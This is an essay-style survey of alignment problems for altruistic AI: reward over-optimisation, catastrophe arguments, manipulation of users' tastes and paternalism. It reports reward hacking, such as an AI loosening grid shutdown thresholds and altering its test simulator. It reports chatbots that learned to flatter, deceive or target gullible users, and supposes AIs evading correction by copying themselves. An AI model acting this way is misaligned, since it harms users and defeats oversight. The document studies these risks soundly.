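Chatbot developers met the same problem when they began using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of continuing this training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised answers to score highly on those models.

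*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the resulting curve. The gold score first rises with the square root of *K*, then levels off and falls. *K* is the divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. It is 0 if nothing has changed and about 5.9 for an AI that always gives the best-scoring of 1,000 answers.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the pattern well beyond the original experiments, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model and in systems that pick the best of several answers. The effect of model size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the size of the trained model made little difference across the two sizes tested in the original work. In a later comparison of methods that train directly on preferences, a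 model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Yet other research found that more capable agents often reached a higher measured reward and a lower true one. A developer therefore can't assume that the problem will shrink or grow with the next model.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation *σ*, and the developer has *M* comparisons between answers, of which a fraction *p* is relevant to any given question. The gain in true reward is then at most about

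> *σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(*pM*))

If *K* is the smaller quantity, the AI could safely optimise harder. If log(*pM*) is smaller, the data are the limit, and more optimisation risks doing harm. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 percent. The formula was tested on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

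These experiments cover only part of the problem for an altruistic AI. They treat the gold model's score as the truth, so they show how far a small model's estimate drifts from a larger model's judgement. They leave out the gap between the larger model's judgement and a person's actual welfare, which a developer can't close by collecting more comparisons if people misjudge what is good for them.

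### Does a capable optimiser end in catastrophe?

A chatbot optimized past the peak of its curve mostly produces bad answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI could cause far more harm. The paper calls an objective "consequentialist" if it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. An other-regarding term that rewards an AI for how well someone fares fits this definition.

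Marklund and colleagues compare two AIs that know nothing about what people want. The first acts at random. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary objective, so it rearranges the world in whatever way scores best, with no reason to leave anything that people need. They call an AI's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two AIs.

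Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information about people's true preferences that the objective must contain to keep a highly capable AI above that threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as arbitrary optimisation gets worse. The second is 1 divided by the highest probability, averaged over the environments the AI might face, with which a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the objective must include about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

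The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The developer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment and never changes it.
- The AI finds the policy that scores highest.
- No single outcome is easy to bring about reliably.
- How good an outcome is for people has nothing to do with which outcomes are attainable.
- Learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

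Marklund and colleagues recognise that the last assumption is the least realistic. Someone who learns that people hate being locked up in one building can guess that they would hate it in another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information can still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

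They illustrate the size of the problem with an AI that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and passed safety tests. The AI loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator that runs the tests, and the risk of a huge blackout grows. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe objective would have to specify millions or billions of them.

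That estimate is open to doubt. Describing an outcome completely takes far more information than picking out one of many safe ones. Suppose the value of arbitrary optimisation, with the theorem's allowance for its variation, is 0.01, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the chance of attaining any outcome is one in a million. The theorem then requires at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as a small photograph. The true requirement could be much larger, but the theorem does not show this, and nobody has measured the quantities it depends on. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of how a catastrophe could happen than as evidence that one is likely.

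### Grounded rewards and a thumbs-down

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose objectives that do change. They expect future AI to learn mostly from its own experience, and they want its rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from the effects of its actions rather than from an expert's judgment of those actions in advance. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. People's reports of their own pain or fatigue also count as grounded.

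A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the developer would use this feedback to adjust the network. An AI told to make paperclips would get a different reward function once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with how people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

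Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), starts with the grounded signals. An AI rewarded for a higher step count can strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless they do cardio. If sleep is also rewarded, it can drug the user. An AI whose reward is a Spanish exam result in five years can make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then bribe the examiner. The AI can also force the user to give good feedback.

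Byrnes thinks tuning doesn't solve this. He imagines a system that chooses among reward functions by setting weights on a hundred real-world signals, and he calls the whole range "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If an AI could dangerously exploit every combination of weights, choosing better among them doesn't help.

Byrnes agrees that correcting an agent after it misbehaves works today and will keep working for a while. Developers who see a simulated boat going in circles to collect points can switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it would treat the correction as an obstacle. It could behave well while gathering resources, or copy itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach.

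Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether people will notice the harm and change the reward before the AI learns to get around them. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on people making that correction, but nothing in it makes the AI want to accept correction, which is a serious omission. But Byrnes's examples all involve an AI that pushes its reward to the limit, and the exercise schedule example showed that a bad measure can still do good when an AI pursues it only part of the way. His argument is therefore strongest against very capable agents, which are the kind Silver and Sutton want to build.

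### What the remedies cost

An AI can protect the person from the worst errors by optimising less. In the example with 1,000 actions, it could choose at random from the 100 that score highest on the measure. Jessica Taylor proposed agents of this kind in 2016 and called them quantilizers. Choosing this way raises what the person gets from 0.1 to about 0.9 if the errors are heavy-tailed, but lowers it from 2.3 to about 1.2 if they are normal. The developer has to decide without knowing which kind of errors the measure has.

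Maier and colleagues would limit optimisation by stopping training early or using a smaller model, because they think people could permanently lose control of the AI. Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes says this might remove the AI's motive for elaborate schemes, along with the long-term planning that makes such an AI valuable.

In chatbot training, developers usually keep the AI close to a policy they already trust by penalising divergence from it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that gives one of three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The system starts out giving the first two answers 49 percent of the time each and the worst one 2 percent, for an average acceptability of 0.74. Its reward is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent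 a spurious score.

If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the worst answer gets the highest reward. With a strong penalty for divergence, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and average acceptability rises to 0.82. With a penalty one fifth as strong, the system gives the worst answer 86 percent of the time, and the average falls to 0.47.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information an objective contains, some choice of objective and some limit on optimisation together do better than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't show where to set the limit. Aouad and colleagues' formula does suggest a value for *K*, but only for errors caused by too few comparisons.

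Heavy tails can make the penalty fail too. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high measured reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. Suppose the trusted policy takes a certain action once in a billion times, and the measured reward for that action is mistakenly set at a million. Taking it once in a thousand times raises the average measured reward by about 1,000 and adds only about 0.013 to *K*. Staying close to the trusted policy also limits what the AI can achieve. An AI that stays close to what doctors already do is unlikely to find a treatment that none of them has thought of.

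Updating the measure removes the assumption that the objective never changes. In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the AI learn people's preferences as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and get feedback on what it has done. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. In chatbots, over-optimisation persists even when developers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain, according to work cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026). That paper proposes a way to predict, before training, how a change to the reward model will alter the chatbot's behaviour. Such forecasts could help developers catch some bad updates early, but people still have to notice what is wrong with the measure, and the AI still has to let them change it.

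Developers can also average measured reward over many people. Suppose each action affects a hundred people equally, and each person's measured reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors mostly cancel, and whichever of the 1,000 actions has the highest average measured reward delivers 3.22 per person, almost as much as the 3.24 an AI would deliver if it saw welfare directly. If half of the variance in each person's error is shared, perhaps because they all wear the same model of tracker, the AI delivers about 2.64, and even with unlimited people it can't get above 2.65.

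Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining different measures of the same goal, but leave the method to future work. A tracker, a medical examination and a conversation with the person should together be more reliable than three trackers, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. If they do share some, an AI that searches thousands of actions for the highest combined score will tend to find actions that all three mistakenly score too highly.

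## Changing the person instead of helping: manipulation

Even with a perfect measure of people's enjoyment, an AI could raise the measure either by giving people more of what they like or by changing what they like. Agents in the orchard games could do only the first, because the value of an apple never changed. People's tastes do change, and an AI that talks to someone every day can help change them. Premise 2 is that the AI cannot raise the measure by changing the person, and it is hard to see what would make that true.

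### Three months of evenings

Suppose Nadia lets an AI plan her free evenings for three months. The AI's reward is her enjoyment, which it measures perfectly. It can choose the crime novels she would read anyway or a slot-machine game on her phone, which she would like a little less at first. If it chooses the game, she will be hooked by the end of the first month, and from then on she will enjoy it far more than she ever enjoyed the novels.

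| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, as she experiences them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Game, as she experiences it | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Game, by her original tastes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

An AI that adds up her enjoyment as she feels it chooses the game, which scores 22 against 15 for the novels. By the tastes she had when she handed over her evenings, the novels score higher, 15 to 12. The instrument's reading is correct, because she really does get 9 a month of enjoyment from the game.

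Now suppose option B is a choir instead. The first month of rehearsals is dull, and then Nadia discovers that she loves singing. The numbers are the same, but most people would now want the AI to choose B. If the game also emptied her bank account, a broader measure would count that harm, but many people would object to the way she came to like the game even if it were free.

### What counts as manipulation

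An AI with an other-regarding reward term manipulates a person when it raises their measured reward by changing their tastes, beliefs, moods or self-confidence in ways that bypass their judgement. Some cases are easy to recognise. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours) and emotional blackmail (threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship).

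Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An example would be a salesman who stokes a fear he himself thinks is exaggerated. The account comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses how it depends on the influencer's intention. This dependence makes the account fit AI systems less well than salesmen. Training could teach a model to stoke fears because frightened users rate it more highly, and this would bypass the users' judgement whether or not the model has any view about how much fear is appropriate.

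Teaching also changes what people value, but it improves their ability to judge. After a year in the choir, Nadia can hear mistakes she used to miss, and she could use that skill to conclude that the choir is bad. Young children are a hard case because they have little judgement to appeal to yet, so a teacher might give a six-year-old gold stars for practising scales. The stars seem acceptable as long as they help the child become able to judge the music, and the child is then free to give it up.

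Persuading people with reasons leaves them free to check the reasons and reject them. It becomes doubtful when the reasons are true but one-sided. For example, a surgeon who wants to operate can describe every real benefit of surgery and never mention that most patients recover without it. The patient then can't take that fact into account when she decides. If the surgeon left it out to get her consent, the conversation was closer to manipulation than to advice.

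Ordinary influence often bypasses judgement. People pick up accents and jokes from their friends without deciding to, and nobody calls that manipulation, because the friends didn't acquire their accents to make others easier to please. An assistant's warm tone is harder to classify. Training may have kept the warmth because users rated warm answers higher. Those users may have liked it for good reason, or it may have made them less critical of the answers, and the ratings alone don't show which.

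An experimenter therefore has to look at both the method and the result, because a good argument can also change people's beliefs and a guilt trip can fail to change them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did so in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues, and separately measured how far people's beliefs or behaviour shifted compared with people who had only read information cards.

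### Whose tastes should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) generalizes Nadia's problem. The usual model of an AI serving a person has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the person has a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function for each state. The AI's actions can change this state as well as the world. A month of the slot-machine game then has two values, 4 and 9, and the designer must choose between them.

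Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight ways of choosing what to do. The table applies them to the slot-machine game, assuming that without the AI Nadia would have kept reading novels and her tastes would not have changed.

| Whose tastes count | Favours | Cost |
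|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Game, 22 to 15 | Rewards the AI for changing her tastes |
| Hers at the end | Game, 27 to 15 | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | Novels, 15 to 12 | Holds her to tastes she may outgrow |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Novels, 15 to 12 | No credit for helping her improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | Novels | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
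| Hers right now, ignoring the future | Novels, 5 to 4 | A less capable AI, and quick tricks still pay |
| One standard that the designer considers correct | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every standard she could have, each of which must rate the AI's plan at least as high as no AI | Novels | Often only inaction passes |

(The 27 in the second row arises because Nadia's final tastes value even the first month of the game at 9.)

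Developers already use some of these standards, usually without having chosen them. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the standard in the first row, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training on human ratings is closer to the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

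### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot's reward is the approval of the people it talks to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards answers the users liked and away from those they disliked, then collected new conversations. The 128,000 starting points covered four kinds of situation.

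In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved of encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with extreme views. In the booking conversations, a tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The question about the weather is the surgeon's kind of persuasion, because it gives the user a reason not to go. In the fourth situation, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

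The smoking conversations are the most similar to Nadia's game, because a change in the user earned the chatbot more approval later. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, which ended after a single answer, the chatbot mainly exploited what users already wanted.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about drug abuse presumably don't reward it for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and a group who gave harmful encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

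Training can reward manipulation even when only a small minority of users are gameable. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable, and encouragement gains one point with each of them but loses one with anyone else. Encouraging everyone then loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the gameable users gains an average of 0.02. Training therefore favours using any cue that distinguishes the two groups.

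Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed, and with 2 percent gameable users they did not change at all. One attempted fix, adding safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying and talked people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

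When Williams and colleagues let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer, but a developer who searched it for openly selfish plans would have found few.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be gameable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many such users exist, but if there are some, a model can learn to find them during training.

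### An update that users liked

OpenAI used feedback from real users for an update to GPT-4o that it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please and agree with the user.

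The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests before the launch, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch based on the users' response. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April.

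Several changes came at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed on their own. Approval is one possible proxy for people's good, and the episode shows that people can approve of a model that its developer withdraws within days.

### What agreement does to people

Flattery can earn a high rating, but it can also change people for the worse, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advice-givers did. In 2,000 online posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

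Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who got a more critical one. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Telling them that the reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

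Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they rated its quality about 9 percent higher. An AI rewarded for high ratings would learn to make people surer of themselves and slower to apologise, though nobody had asked for either effect. The experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the critical one lowering people's confidence. They also measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not what they later did.

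Some other experiments have found similar effects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes one in which people who had talked to agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which more agreement did not always increase trust. The effect depended on the task and on how the model expressed its agreement.

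The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used automated classifiers on 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude to look for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three risks.

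The users usually took an active part, and many asked for the verdicts and scripts that worried the researchers. Rewards based on human preferences don't always favour such answers. Sharma and colleagues took 360 conversations designed to invite them, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among the replies. This did not much change how common the risky replies were.

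Researchers disagree about how much of today's sycophancy comes from rewarding approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that most of it arises earlier, when models learn to predict text and imitate example answers, and that training on preferences plays a secondary role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings. One group found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, a second test didn't find it in OpenAI's models of this kind, and researchers who compared 17 models concluded that alignment training makes it stronger. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of the evidence for such amplification is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. For an other-regarding term, the origin of sycophancy matters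 less than which behavior the reward encourages. If people rate agreement more highly, a reward for high ratings will preserve sycophancy wherever it came from.

### Can a designer remove the incentive?

A designer could record Nadia's tastes once and always reward the AI by that record. This would protect her from the slot-machine game, but it would also stop the AI from suggesting the choir. If she joined by herself, the AI would have a reason to steer her back to her novels. The outcome is worse if the designer records someone's tastes at a bad time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If the AI learns his tastes when he already believes the theories, it will keep showing them to him and pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. Asking him about his tastes again every year may not help, since he may ask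 for more conspiracy theories.

An AI that judges outcomes by a person's original tastes may still change those tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants tied to their users' past preferences could slow changes in a society's shared values.

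*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to remove the AI's incentive to change people. The designer maps the routes by which the AI's actions affect its reward and marks some part of the world, here Nadia's tastes, as a "delicate state". The AI then calculates its reward as if her tastes had followed their natural course, so it gets no credit for effects that pass through them. The slot-machine game now scores 12, which is less than the novels score.

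But this makes the AI indifferent to whether her tastes change, so it has no reason to protect them. Suppose a third option is worth 5.1 a month by her natural tastes but also leaves her addicted. The AI would choose it over the novels for the extra 0.1. The designer also has to know how her tastes would have developed without the AI, which nobody can observe.

Short horizons are simpler to arrange. An AI that looks one month ahead picks the novels, which are worth 5 against 4 for the game, while an AI that looks two months ahead picks the game, which is then worth 13 against 10. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where the AI can change someone once, permanently. They prove that if the changed person's average reward can be higher than any possible without the change, an AI that adds up reward as the person experiences it will make the change, given a long enough horizon. A painful start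 only lengthens the horizon needed. If the first month of the game were worth −100 instead of 4, the game's total would still pass the novels' total in month 28.

Other kinds of influence raise the reward immediately and do harm later. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust over time, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Flattery is similar. OpenAI admitted in its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes including slow harms, such as the loss of skills, in training rewards. That should discourage flattery, but an AI that plans for a person's reward a year from now also has time to reshape the person. A designer who changes only the horizon therefore has to accept one of these risks to reduce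 the other.

Finally, the reward could depend on whether people endorse the change on reflection. But if someone asks Nadia after three months, she may well endorse the game, because it has changed the tastes she reflects with. Sharma and colleagues' data contain examples of this test both succeeding and failing. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Other users adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most kept believing them. Their conversations got more thumbs-up than average.

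*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how a preference changed before deciding whether an AI should follow it. The AI has more reason to follow a preference that changed because the person thought over all the relevant information. This test is sensible, and it distinguishes the choir from the game better than any total does. But a developer would need a reliable history of how each person came to want what they want, and a rating doesn't include one.

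### An assistant that changes nobody

A tutor or therapist who never changed anyone would be useless. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. This is a good objection to the stricter remedies and also to premise 2, which, taken literally, describes an AI that can't teach anyone to enjoy anything.

One compromise is to limit influence without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, one relative to a baseline and one for any single step. Such caps would slow an AI that was reshaping people quickly and give others time to notice. But the choir and the slot-machine game both raise the value of option B from 4 to 9 in the same month, so a cap strict enough to stop the game would also stop the choir.

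The last row of the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, has the same difficulty. It permits the AI to change someone as long as the plan scores at least as high as having no AI under every reward function the person could come to have. Under Nadia's original tastes, the choir scores 12 and the novels 15, so the choir fails.

Those original tastes seem to leave out Nadia's wishes about which tastes to have, though. Before her first rehearsal, she might already have wished she loved singing, but she probably never wished she loved slot machines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such preferences about one's own preferences, and suggest adding a way to do so. An AI could then ask her beforehand which changes she would welcome. To answer well, she would need an honest description of each option. An AI whose reward depends on her answer has an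 incentive to slant that description, so someone else would have to supply or check it.

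## Overruling people for their own good: paternalism

An AI could lock the slot-machine game on Nadia's phone, without changing her tastes, because it had decided that novels were better for her. That would be paternalism, and it would make premise 3 false, since Nadia would lose her say over her own evenings. Even a well-meaning AI with an accurate measure could do this, because an agent that cares how someone's life goes has a reason to interfere whenever that person seems about to make it go worse.

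### What counts as paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and does so only because he believes the interference will do that person good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if the riders' own safety is the lawmakers' only reason for it.

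Dworkin counts lying and withholding information as interference, so his definition of paternalism overlaps with manipulation. Because the two problems need different remedies, it helps to use "paternalism" more narrowly, for cases where an AI stops a person from acting on her wants and beliefs without changing them. A manipulative AI changes what she wants or believes until she makes the choice it prefers.

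John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. If nobody can warn the man because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist may stop him anyway.

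The kind of mistake a person is making also matters. A weak paternalist would force a seat belt on a driver who prefers safety to convenience, because leaving it off defeats the driver's own aim. A strong paternalist would also force a helmet on a rider who really does prefer the wind in her hair to safety, because the paternalist considers her preference wrong. *Internal and External Paternalism* makes a similar distinction in medicine, between patients who are mistaken by their own standards and patients who are mistaken only by someone else's.

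### Two kinds of altruism

Economists make a related distinction between two kinds of altruist. A preference-respecting altruist wants the other person to be well off by that person's own standards, so in the basic formula the weight *w* goes on the other person's own reward. A paternalistic altruist wants the other person to have particular goods, such as food, schooling or health, so the weight goes on the amount of those goods.

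Suppose Lena's brother can give her either 50 euros in cash, which she would spend on cigarettes and a concert, or 50 euros' worth of vegetables. She values the cash at 8 and the vegetables at 5, but the cash changes her health by −1 and the vegetables change it by +2. If her brother respects her preferences, the cash brings him 8*w* and the vegetables 5*w*, so he gives her the cash. If he cares only about her health, the cash brings him −*w* and the vegetables 2*w*, so he gives her the vegetables. This gift doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty, so it isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense. But if he could also close the tobacconist's, caring only about her health would give him a reason to do it.

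The altruistic agents in the orchard games were preference-respecting, because their reward included the other agent's own reward. An AI rewarded for a user's step count or blood pressure is paternalistic. Even a preference-respecting altruist can overrule someone if he thinks she is about to make a mistake by her own standards.

### Why people restrict each other's choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 participants in Cologne decide which options another participant could choose from. Each menu had three options, each a pair of payments. On one menu, the recipient could take nothing that day and 15 euros in six months, 3 euros that day and 10 later, or 5 euros that day and 1 later. The deciders could remove options, or leave the menu alone and send advice. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed.

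The deciders removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time and the most patient one 5.1 percent of the time, and 38.3 percent of them never removed anything. When they restricted a menu, they said 65 percent of the time that the smaller menu was better for the recipient. A taste for control explains little of this. In another version, the experimenters assigned the recipients' exchange rates, so the deciders had no impatience to disapprove of. They made restrictions they considered helpful in 11.7 percent of those rounds, compared with 26 percent in the main version.

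Economists often defend such restrictions as a remedy for present bias, the excessive pull of an immediate reward. Delaying every payment by a week removes that pull, but it didn't make the deciders restrict the menus any less. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. They did take some account of the recipients' feelings. Among people who said they were impatient, they demanded substantially more patience from those who said they often regretted their decisions than from those who said they were happy being impatient.

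When deciders knew less, they went by their own ideals. More patient deciders demanded more patience from others. Deciders also tended to assume, wrongly, that others would choose much as they did, so patient and impatient deciders expected their restrictions to make a difference about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were systematically misguided even by the deciders' own aims. An AI could impose misguided restrictions on far more people. Hewson's kindness formula builds in the deciders' mistake by having the AI assume that other people's reward functions resemble its own.

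### The argument that a benevolent AI would overrule people

Ruth is 58 and refuses an operation that her AI doctor expects to save her life. Omar is planning a dive in a flooded cave that his AI assistant considers far too dangerous. The argument that an altruistic AI would overrule both of them has five premises:

1. The AI does whatever it expects to be best for the person.
2. People sometimes choose what is worse for them.
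3. The AI is confident that it can tell when they do.
4. It can overrule them without doing more harm than good by its own estimate.
5. Nothing else in its objective counts against overruling them.

An other-regarding reward term aims to make the first premise true. The second is hard to deny, and some writers think it is nearly enough to justify paternalism. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises the case for coercion by saying that people make many mistakes, some of which endanger their lives, so it seems odd to insist on freedom of choice. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, puts the argument more generally: if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to.

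The fourth premise becomes more plausible as AI becomes more capable. A chatbot that refuses to book Omar's trip only sends him to another website, but an AI that controlled the booking system, his car and his bank account could keep him at home. A capable AI could also explain the danger well, and persuading someone with good reasons is not overruling them. But some people, like Ruth, hear the reasons and still refuse.

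A designer can do the most about the third and fifth premises. The designer can keep the AI unsure of what people want, or add something to its objective that protects their choices.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. The robot is therefore purely altruistic, but can't see the reward it is supposed to raise. For example, it can learn that someone wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

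Because the person and the robot get the same reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. In one example, a person makes two items by hand, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would probably infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

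Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to work out when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the plan is Ruth's operation. By her own standards, it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0. Ruth knows more than the AI about what matters to her, but she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. The AI can expect

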